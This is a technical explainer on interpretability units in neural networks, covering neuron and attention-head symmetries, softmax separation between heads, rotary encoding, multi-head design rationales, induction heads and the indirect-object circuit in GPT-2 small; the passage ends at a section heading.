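# Attention heads, experts and layers as units of analysis in neural networks

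## What it means for an architecture to single out a unit

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Before training, its designers fix the architecture, which specifies which matrices multiply which vectors, where the nonlinear functions are applied, and the order of the steps. Training then sets the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network produces its outputs, and to do so they must first divide it into parts. The smallest candidate part is the neuron, a single number that the network computes. Attention heads, experts and layers are larger candidates. These are all architectural units because the network's equations keep each one separate from others of its kind. Analysts can instead look for learned directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons that are found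 to track some property of the input.

The network's equations give a reason to favor neurons among these candidates, even before any training or measurement. With some changes, the same reasoning applies to larger parts of the network.

### The transformer in outline

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and later language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as a learned vector for the token. A series of layers adds to it, and a final matrix turns the result into scores for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every other component reads from it through one linear map and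 adds its result back through another.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the positions it may read from, turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and adds a blend of what it reads to the stream. The feed-forward sublayer handles each position on its own. It multiplies the stream vector x by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear activation function σ to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix, giving W₂σ(W₁x). The outputs of σ are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream coordinates. In some models, each layer has several feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small map called the router picks a few of them to run on each token.

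### Why a neuron has a status of its own

The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied to the vector (−2, 1), it gives (0, 1), and rotating that result 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (−0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, it takes (−2, 1) to (−2.12, −0.71), and ReLU then returns (0, 0) because both numbers are negative.

So ReLU does not commute with the rotation. W₂ cannot recover (0, 1) either, because no matrix maps (0, 0) to (0, 1). Swapping the two coordinates, however, is harmless. The swap takes (−2, 1) to (1, −2), ReLU gives (1, 0), and swapping back recovers (0, 1). Doubling one coordinate is also harmless if the next matrix halves it.

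In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified every invertible matrix that can be applied before an activation function with the same result as applying some other matrix after it. For ReLU, these matrices reorder the neurons, multiply each neuron by a positive number, or do both. For the sigmoid function, they only reorder the neurons. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. They also proved that, for ReLU, any finite set of half-lines that every permitted matrix maps onto itself must lie along the neuron axes. The neurons can therefore be recovered from the list of permitted matrices alone.

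The residual stream is the case with no activation function. Pick any rotation R, replace every stream vector x with Rx, replace every reading matrix W with WRᵀ, and multiply every writing matrix by R. Each sublayer then receives WRᵀRx, which is just Wx, and the network computes exactly what it did before with entirely different numbers in the stream. (This ignores a small complication from the normalisation step at the start of each sublayer.)

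A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture treats differently from rotated ones, which can lead features to align with them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mostly reserve "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis, arguing that it makes little sense to ask what an arbitrary axis means. They add that a privileged basis only makes alignment possible, and that features often fail to align.

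Godfrey and colleagues looked for the effect in trained image classifiers. They counted how many units at one point in a ResNet-50, a standard vision network, matched some predefined visual concept, first along the neuron axes and then along rotated ones. The count fell as they rotated further from the neuron axes. They repeated this on a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at that point, and on a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU there. The count did not fall in either network, and it rose in the ConvNeXt. This is the pattern the algebra predicts, although the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation, so their counts had less room to fall.

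### From axes to blocks

A test for axes does not apply directly to a head or an expert, because each is a group of numbers and weights. To generalise the test, we list every symmetry, meaning every change to the weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) strictly define such a symmetry as a transformation g of the weights θ for which f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and inputs x. An architecture singles out a partition into blocks if every symmetry maps each whole block onto a block.

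Suppose an analyst groups four neurons in one feed-forward sublayer as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Exchanging neurons 2 and 3, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged but breaks up both pairs. The pairing therefore fails the test, because it comes from the analyst and not from the architecture. Every other way of pairing the neurons fails too. The only divisions that pass are the division into single neurons and the trivial one that puts the whole sublayer in one block.

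The outcome is different for attention heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a brute-force check of all 40,320 reorderings of the eight coordinates in an attention sublayer with two heads of four coordinates each. The only reorderings that left the output unchanged (to within 10⁻⁹) were the 1,152 that kept each head's coordinates together. That count is the product of 24 orders within one head, 24 within the other, and 2 ways to arrange the heads.

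We can use rotations, but not reorderings, to test whether the four axes inside a head are also special, because a reordering always maps axes onto axes. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) notes that a symmetry can only rescale a single neuron, but can apply any invertible linear map to a head's output space. An architecture can therefore single out a block without singling out any axis inside it, so knowing that heads are separate is no reason to read meaning into coordinate 3 of a head. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that some position encodings restrict which linear maps are possible. The same test could be applied to experts, because the router sends a token to some and not to others, and to layers, because they run in a fixed order.

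A partition might survive every known symmetry and fail under one that nobody has found, so the test is reliable only if the list of symmetries is complete. Mathematicians have shown that it is for some architectures. For networks with the tanh activation function, Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, any two weight settings with the same function differ only by reordering neurons and flipping their signs. In a ReLU network, if a neuron never fires, one can alter its bias in ways that no reordering or rescaling reproduces, and the output stays the same. Such changes depend on the particular weights, which is why the definition requires a change that works for all weights. For multi-head attention, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that the known symmetries are the only ones outside a negligible set of weight settings.

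### Separation, specialisation and explanation

Calling an attention head a unit can mean that the architecture keeps it apart from other heads (separation), that training has given it a single function (specialisation), or that describing the network in terms of its heads explains well what the network does. It is easy to establish separation and then wrongly assume the other two.

An architecture can separate a unit from others without giving it a distinct function. The separation already exists in an untrained network with random weights, where no head or neuron does anything in particular. After training, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they take part in several unrelated behaviours (a monosemantic neuron takes part in one). This varies even among neurons that sit in a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image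 classifier, detect curves and little else, while in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" explains polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions or units, so the features overlap. The paper demonstrates this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions with a matrix W and then recover them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When most features were present at once, it kept the five most important and dropped the others. As features became rarer, it stored additional ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more crowded arrangements. A linear version without the ReLU never stored more than five.

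Five dimensions have room for only five mutually perpendicular directions, so any extra feature interferes with some other one. But features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, and the ReLU filters out small errors. If the five dimensions are neurons, some of them must represent several of the 20 features. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far the toy model carries over to real networks, but it is enough to show that separate units need not be specialised.

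Researchers can test how closely the representations in trained networks align with individual neurons by stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start, through a small connecting map. Godfrey and colleagues allowed the map only to reorder and rescale neurons, and the stitched network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. With an arbitrary linear map plus an offset, which can mix neurons freely, it lost almost nothing. Much of what two networks share therefore seems to match up neuron by neuron, but some of it is spread across neurons and can't be recovered by reordering and rescaling them.

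The usual way to test for specialisation is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part's output and measuring what gets worse. The result depends on the replacement. In a LessWrong comment, Caples and Neuhaus give the example of a task on computer code. If they set learned directions to zero, a direction that only encodes "this is Python" counts as essential, even though it is the same in every example. If they set each direction to its average over the task instead, that one keeps its value, so only directions that vary between examples can count as essential. Ablation on one task also cannot show that a part has a single function, since the part may matter just as much to other, untested tasks.

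The other two claims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. In word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, no axis has special status, but a direction for gender, which is not an architectural unit, explains well why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Conversely, a neuron with one clean function may be one of thousands that contribute to a behaviour, and a list of thousands of such neurons does not yet explain the behaviour.

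### Special coordinates that the architecture does not explain

Individual coordinates of the residual stream don't look like random directions in practice, although the argument about rotations implies they should. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports the same pattern in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates.

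They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each sublayer, depends slightly on the axes, but the outliers remained when they used a version that does not. They also considered rounding error in the arithmetic, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the sublayers did as well as the ordinary one. In one of these models, all sublayers shared a single rotation, and the outliers moved from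 the stream's axes to the axes in which the sublayers compute. The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates. They provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam but said that some other mechanism might still be at work.

Adam is a plausible cause because it scales each weight's step using a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that squaring each entry of a vector does not commute with rotating the vector, while reordering the entries or flipping their signs causes no such problem. This is the same argument as for ReLU, applied to the training procedure instead of the network.

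Later experiments support the claim that the Adam optimiser causes a privileged basis. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model of 12 million parameters twice. With Adam, the model's excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100. With stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule that has no preferred axes, it stayed near 0, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The two optimisers differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) narrows it down using models of 130 million parameters. AdamW, a variant of Adam, produced the outlier pattern, while SOAP, which does its scaling in rotated coordinates, largely avoided it. These models are small by current standards, but the results point in the same direction.

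Training can affect the inside of a head in the same way. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside each head. Under stochastic gradient descent, the two models in each pair continued to match up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%. Training can therefore give a role to an axis that the architecture leaves arbitrary, so an analyst who finds a striking coordinate has to ask whether it comes from the architecture or from training.

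It is less clear how much a transformer benefits from such axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw no loss in performance when they rotated the residual stream during training, but Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the parameter space. These results need not conflict, because rotating the parameter space can mix weights that rotating the residual stream keeps separate.

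## How the softmax separates one attention head from another

A neuron counts as a unit of analysis because its activation function acts on one number at a time. Attention's nonlinear step is the softmax, with no activation function applied to the queries, keys or values. The softmax acts on each head's scores separately, so it is the place to look for a boundary between heads.

### From the stream to a head's output

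Take a residual stream with d coordinates and a head of size dₕ, which Elhage and colleagues put at 64 or 128 in many models. The head has four weight matrices. Q, K and V each turn a stream vector into dₕ numbers, and O turns dₕ numbers back into a stream vector. (Papers usually write them as W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O.) The head computes its output at position i in five steps:

1. It forms a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, and a key kⱼ = Kxⱼ and a value vⱼ = Vxⱼ for every position j that it may read from. In a language model, these are position i and all earlier ones.
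2. It scores each of these positions: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₕ. The division keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head.
3. The softmax turns the scores into weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. The head takes the weighted sum of the values: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.
5. It adds Orᵢ to the stream.

The weights aᵢⱼ for all pairs of positions make up the head's attention pattern. Every head in the sublayer goes through the same steps with its own four matrices.

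This separation is hard to see in code for attention, which usually stacks the results r₁, r₂ and so on from all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single wide matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation, because a wide matrix made of the blocks O₁ and O₂, applied to r₁ stacked on r₂, gives O₁r₁ + O₂r₂. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

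Steps 3 and 4 separate one head from another, because a single set of weights multiplies all dₕ value coordinates of one head and a different set multiplies those of the next. The sum alone does not separate them, since any product of a matrix and a vector splits into a sum along any grouping of the coordinates. One could cut the long vector in the middle of a head and still add up the two parts.

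### The QK and OV circuits

Substituting the first step into the later ones removes the queries, keys and values from the equations. The score becomes xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ / √dₕ, and the head's output becomes Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ. The product QᵀK, called the head's QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to, and the product OV, called its OV circuit, determines what the head copies from them.

Both products are d × d matrices with rank at most dₕ. With d = 1,024 and dₕ = 64, each has more than a million entries, but the QK circuit can compare positions through only 64 independent directions of the stream, and the OV circuit can carry only 64 numbers from one position to another.

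Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment on transformers that have only attention sublayers. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity of attention is in computing the patterns.

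The division into two circuits limits what one head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit determines only how strongly "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit determines only how attending to "keep" changes the prediction. The head must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. Two heads could avoid the problem, with one attending to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at".

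### Changes that cancel inside a head

Reordering the heads doesn't change the sublayer's output, because it only reorders the terms of a sum. The matrices within a single head can be changed in far more ways without affecting the output. For any invertible dₕ × dₕ matrix M, we can replace Q with MQ and K with M⁻ᵀK, where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse. The QK circuit stays the same because QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀK = QᵀK. Similarly, replacing V with NV and O with ON⁻¹ leaves the OV circuit unchanged for any invertible N, which can be chosen independently of M.

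Suppose a head has two query-key coordinates and M adds the second coordinate of each query to the first. The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were at right angles, become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. To compensate, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1). All four scores between these queries and keys stay the same.

The angle between two queries therefore depends on how the weights happen to be written. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that angles and lengths measured among queries, or among keys, are not properties of the function the model computes. Measurements on the residual stream don't have this particular problem, because M doesn't act on the stream. An analyst can also work from the products QᵀK and OV, which M and N don't change. The singular vectors of these products are candidates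 for units smaller than a head.

Some parameters have no effect on the output. Many models add a fixed vector b, called a bias, to every key. This shifts every score for position i by the same amount, qᵢ·b, and a softmax gives the same weights when all its inputs shift equally. Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that such a bias can take any value without changing the output, at least when no position encoding acts on the keys after the bias. A bias on the values is also redundant. The attention weights add up to 1, so the value bias contributes the same vector whatever the attention pattern is, and a bias on the sublayer's output could supply that vector instead.

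*Functional Equivalence in Attention* tests how much these arbitrary coordinates matter in trained networks. In six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, the researchers reset the first attention sublayer and retrained it from different random starts, keeping everything else fixed. They then blended the weights of two such versions. Loss typically rises partway between two sets of trained weights, and the size of this rise is the loss barrier. When they reordered the heads of one version to match those of the other, 62–91% of the barrier remained. When they also searched for the best M and N for each pair of heads, only about 7–12% remained, so much of the apparent difference between two matched heads was a difference in coordinates. The result doesn't extend to whole models, because the barrier stayed when they retrained every layer on large datasets.

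### What rotary position encoding changes

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a plane, and rotates the vector within each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. The speed of rotation differs between planes. The rotations affect the score between a query at position i and a key at position j only through the difference between their angles in each plane. The QK circuit therefore becomes a family of matrices QᵀR(Δ)K, one for each distance Δ = i − j.

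There is now a rotation R(Δ) between Q and K, so M cancels only if it commutes with R(Δ) at every distance. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) states that only two changes remain possible within each plane: rotating the queries and keys by the same angle, and multiplying the queries by a positive number while dividing the keys by it. A head of size 64 has 32 planes with two free numbers each, so M has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the value side keeps its full freedom because the rotation doesn't apply to the values.

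RoPE thus gives a head some internal structure by dividing its query-key space into distinct planes, which can't be exchanged because they turn at different speeds. *RACE* (2026), which shrinks trained heads by deleting some of their query-key coordinates, proves that such deletions are compatible with RoPE only if they remove complete pairs. The two axes within a plane remain arbitrary, and so, according to Yao and colleagues, do the angles between queries, since one can stretch some planes more than others.

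Once an analyst removes the arbitrary coordinates, the weights alone carry some information about a head's behaviour. To measure how much position can alter a head's scores, Bento compares QᵀR(Δ)K with QᵀK. Its measure ρ is the squared size of their difference divided by the squared size of QᵀK, averaged over distances Δ of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length. None of the permitted changes to the weights affects ρ.

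Bento compared ρ with a score for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model had ρ values in the lowest 7–30%. This fits the idea that these heads match content and depend little on distance. But ρ measures only what a head could do with position, and a head with a low value isn't necessarily an induction head.

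### Why the boundary depends on the patterns

Every change so far either moves a whole head or stays inside one. A small example shows why mixing two heads is different. Suppose an attention sublayer has two heads with one value coordinate each. Token A has value 1 for head 1 and 0 for head 2, written (1, 0), and token B has the values (0, 1). If head 1 attends only to A and head 2 attends only to B, each head outputs 1, so the joint output is (1, 1).

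If we rotate the plane of the two value coordinates 45 degrees clockwise before attention, A's values become (0.71, −0.71) and B's become (0.71, 0.71). Head 1 still reads the first coordinate of A and head 2 still reads the second coordinate of B, and both are now 0.71. Rotating the output (0.71, 0.71) back by 45 degrees gives (0, 1) instead of the original (1, 1), so this rotation is not a symmetry.

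If both heads attend to A, however, the rotation does not change the output, which is (1, 0). The rotated heads produce 0.71 and −0.71, and rotating these values back gives (1, 0) again.

Most real patterns fall between these extremes. Let head 1 put a proportion p of its attention on A and the rest on B, and let head 2 put a proportion q on A and the rest on B. The original output is (p, 1 − q), and the output with the rotation is (q, 1 − q). The error is p − q, the difference between the two patterns. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, mixing the heads changes the output by only 0.1. Two heads are therefore clearly distinct on inputs where their patterns differ a lot, and less distinct as the patterns become more similar.

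*Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves the general version of this argument. If no two heads have the same QK circuit, none of these circuits is zero, and the outputs of all heads add up to zero on every input, then every OV circuit must be zero. So no combination of heads can reproduce another head with a different QK circuit. The proof multiplies out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of exponential terms that can't cancel one another on all inputs. The list of symmetries in the earlier section is complete only under a similar condition, that the heads' QK circuits all differ and their weight matrices have full rank.

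Heads with separate scores would be less distinct without the softmax. If a design used the scores directly as weights, and a third head's scores always equaled the sum of those of heads 1 and 2, then heads 1 and 2 could together copy everything head 3 copies, provided their OV circuits had rank to spare. Head 3 would then be unnecessary. Ordinary attention rules out this replacement because adding two sets of scores does not add their softmax weights.

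When two heads have the same QK circuit, they have the same attention pattern on every input, and their combined output depends on their OV circuits only through the sum O₁V₁ + O₂V₂. Adding any matrix to the first OV circuit and subtracting it from the second leaves this sum unchanged, and is possible as long as both circuits stay within the rank limit. The two heads are therefore equivalent to a single head with 2dₕ value coordinates, and dividing it into two is as arbitrary as grouping neurons into pairs.

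Trained weights will almost never make two QK circuits exactly equal, so the theorem applies to nearly every model. But its guarantee can be weak in practice, because it covers all possible stream vectors, and real text produces only a small part of them. Two heads with different QK circuits might both attend to the previous token on almost all the text a model processes. On that text, it makes no difference which head carries which part of the OV content. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matters when reading weights. A head may have no effect for some token simply because another head attends to the same token and already produces the needed effect. An analyst who studied only the first head would miss this. Researchers have measured similar patterns across heads in trained models.

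### Why designers use many heads

In the two-token example, a single head with both value coordinates can only output averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinates of any such average add up to 1, so outputting (1, 1) requires a second head. In a passage that Morrow quotes, "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives this reason for using several heads: they can read different information from different positions at once, which the averaging in a single head prevents.

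Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove versions of this claim. One of their tasks is to find both the smallest and the largest number in a list of n whole numbers between 1 and M, with only a linear classifier after the attention sublayer. If one head finds the smallest number and another finds the largest, the size they need grows only with the logarithm of M. If a single head does both, its number of value coordinates times roughly the number of bits in each must be at least about the smaller of √M and n/2. An attention pattern that favours large numbers gives small ones little weight, so the values of the small numbers have to stand out strongly to survive the averaging. A pattern that favours small numbers has the opposite problem.

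Their other task is exclusive-or, which for two bits is true when exactly one of them is 1. One head's outputs for 01 and 10 always lie on the straight line between its outputs for 00 and 11, so no linear classifier can separate the true cases from the false ones, however large the head is. Two heads are enough, because one can compute AND and the other OR. For n bits, Hsu and Xu show that the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial that reads their output must be at least n. These bounds depend on a weak readout, and a real transformer has a feed-forward sublayer after attention that could help separate the cases.

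Having many heads helps with more than parallel reading. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations of the form "token u should attend to token v" one sublayer can store with a given total number of key coordinates across its heads. If there are far more tokens than the d stream coordinates, the vectors that represent the tokens have to overlap. Adler proves that to store m′ relations among m tokens, the total number of key coordinates must grow at least in proportion to (m′/d)·log(m²/m′).

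Because of the overlap, each relation a head stores adds a little noise to its other scores. Dividing the relations among several heads reduces the noise in each one, even though each head then has fewer key coordinates. This helps even if every token has exactly one target and so doesn't need to read from two places at once. In a simplified model that keeps the highest score from any head in place of the softmax, the best number of heads grew in proportion to the number of tokens divided by d. Using several heads still helped when Adler restored the softmax and the values, and in a full transformer block with fixed token vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

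The capacity argument depends on a nonlinear step that keeps noise in one head from affecting the others. Adler cites GPT-2 training runs that fit this account. In those runs, reducing the number of heads at a fixed model width made ordinary attention worse but improved a variant without the softmax. Adler's own theory and experiments concern a single layer, so they can't show how much of the benefit in a deep model comes from reduced noise.

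Morrow suggests another explanation: a model with more heads might do better partly because fewer of its weights are redundant, whatever those heads represent. In a sublayer with one head of size d, the free choices of M and N make half of the weights redundant. Splitting the same number of weights among H heads of size d/H reduces the redundant share to 1/(2H), or one sixteenth with eight heads. This can't be the whole explanation, since by that count heads of size 1 would be best, and Morrow notes that they are the least able to represent complicated patterns.

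None of these reasons requires a head to have a single function. In Adler's account, a head holds a batch of relations that may have nothing in common except that they don't interfere much with each other. The pressure to use many heads could therefore produce polysemantic heads.

### Designs that share or mix parts of heads

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This takes a lot of memory, which several designs reduce by letting heads share keys and values.

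In grouped-query attention, the heads in each group share the same K and V. Each head keeps its own Q, softmax and O, so two heads in a group can still attend to different positions, but they read the same dₕ numbers from any given position. Multi-query attention uses one group for the whole sublayer. Adler interprets these designs as changes to key capacity, where sharing one set of keys and values among all heads loses some quality and going back to several groups recovers it.

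Sharing also ties the heads' coordinates together. A change M to the shared keys must come with the same change to the queries of every head in the group, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows for rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) makes the corresponding point about values. Sharing also limits reordering. Swapping heads within a group, or swapping whole groups of equal size, leaves the output unchanged, but moving a head to another group on its own changes it. By the test of symmetries, the architecture singles out both the heads and the groups.

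If two heads in one group have equal patterns, their joint contribution is (O₁ + O₂)V. This product has rank at most dₕ, so a single head could replace both exactly. In ordinary attention, the sum O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ can have rank up to 2dₕ, so one head may not be able to represent it.

Multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, makes it harder to say which parts belong to a head. One matrix compresses each token's stream vector into a shorter latent vector c, and every head uses its own matrices to expand c into its own keys and values (*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, 2025). *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes a configuration that stores 512 numbers for c and 64 for a rotary key that all heads share. Each head adds its scores from the latent and rotary parts before its softmax.

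This description gives each head its own keys, but one can compute the same function with keys that all heads share. Let U be the matrix that expands the latent vector c into a head's keys. The latent part of the score is q·(Uc), which equals (Uᵀq)·c, so one can fold U into the queries and let all heads use c itself as their key. One can treat the values similarly, because a head can take the weighted sum of the latent vectors first and expand the result afterwards. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) explains that generation then works like multi-query attention with longer queries. Whether a head has its own keys therefore depends on how one writes the equations, but both versions have a separate softmax for every head.

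The rotary part needs its own key because a position-dependent rotation between q and U would prevent the folding. Since the latent part has no rotation, it has the same symmetry as attention without RoPE, where any invertible M cancels.

Other designs mix the heads using a learned table of coefficients. If the mixing comes after the softmax, each head uses a blend of all the patterns. Each original pattern therefore multiplies a blend of all the OV circuits, and the rank of that blend can exceed dₕ. If the mixing comes before the softmax, each pattern depends on a blend of all the QK circuits. In either case the number of separate softmaxes stays the same, but a head's own query, key, value and output weights no longer match one pattern with one OV circuit. An analyst would do better to start from each softmax and collect everything that feeds into it and everything that its output multiplies.

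In the extreme case of mixing, a design adds the scores of all heads into a single score. Such a design has only one head, as Adler notes, because a sum of dot products is the dot product of the concatenated queries and keys.

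## What single attention heads have been found to do

Each attention head has its own softmax, which makes heads distinct and also convenient to study. GPT-2 small, which much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so an analyst has 144 heads to examine, compared with about 37,000 neurons. A head's attention pattern shows directly which tokens it read from, and an analyst can replace its output without changing the rest of the sublayer.

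None of this guarantees that a head has a function anyone can describe. The first good evidence that some heads do came from very small models.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two layers and no feed-forward sublayers. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Ada Byron" and later reaches "Ada" again:

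1. At "Byron", the previous-token head attends one position back and copies the identity of "Ada" into the stream. The stream at "Byron" now also records that "Ada" came before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head forms its query from the current token.
3. Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Byron" matches the query.
4. The induction head attends to "Byron", and its OV circuit raises the score of "Byron" as the next token.

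Step 3 is called key composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's key. A one-layer model can't do this, since the key at "Byron" would contain nothing about the token before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another version that works through the query. A duplicate-token head writes the position of the earlier "Ada" into the stream at the second "Ada", and the induction head uses that position to find the token after the earlier "Ada".

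Such mechanisms are hard to identify from the weights of large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and make that token more likely. Using random tokens rules out heads that only predict plausible continuations. The definition doesn't specify how the head does this, and scores on the test form a continuum, although some heads clearly stand out.

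Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of this ability. They supported this claim in small attention-only models by removing heads, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

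They also proposed that in large models the same heads can match words that are similar rather than identical. For example, a head might find a French word similar in meaning to the current English one, then predict a translation of what followed it. They had examples of this behaviour but could not yet show the mechanism.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One can find the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. They identified 26 heads that together do something close to this, and sorted them into seven classes.

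| Class of head | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals the repetition and where the first "John" is |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
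| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | names, mainly "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | mostly names | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, they worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent to one chosen destination with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. Then they measured how much this reduced the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", which averaged 3.56 in the intact model. Three name movers stood out when the destination was the final scores, and four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") stood out when it was the name movers' queries.

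They then tested the proposed roles separately. To test whether name movers copy whatever name they attend to, they passed the stream vectors of many names through the OV circuits of the three name mover heads and on to the final scores. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The useful part of the induction heads' output in this circuit is the position of the first "John". Their success on the standard test, which uses repeated random tokens, would suggest that they predict "went" after the second "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information coming from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the gap between the names fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.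 A head can therefore meet the definition of an induction head and still contribute something else to a particular task.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, 87% of the gap remained. So the circuit's 26 heads are enough for most of the behaviour as long as the feed-forward sublayers keep running, which they did in all the main experiments. Without any feed-forward sublayers after the first, the model could not do the task at all.

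A more demanding test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and see whether the two still agree. They still agreed when randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original gap, so the circuit leaves out parts that the model can use.

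Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. Because the circuit relies on detecting repetition, they expected an extra sentence that mentions Mary again to confuse the model. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John caused no such problem. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The task remains a standard test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new results can be compared with a known circuit.

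### Whether the same roles recur

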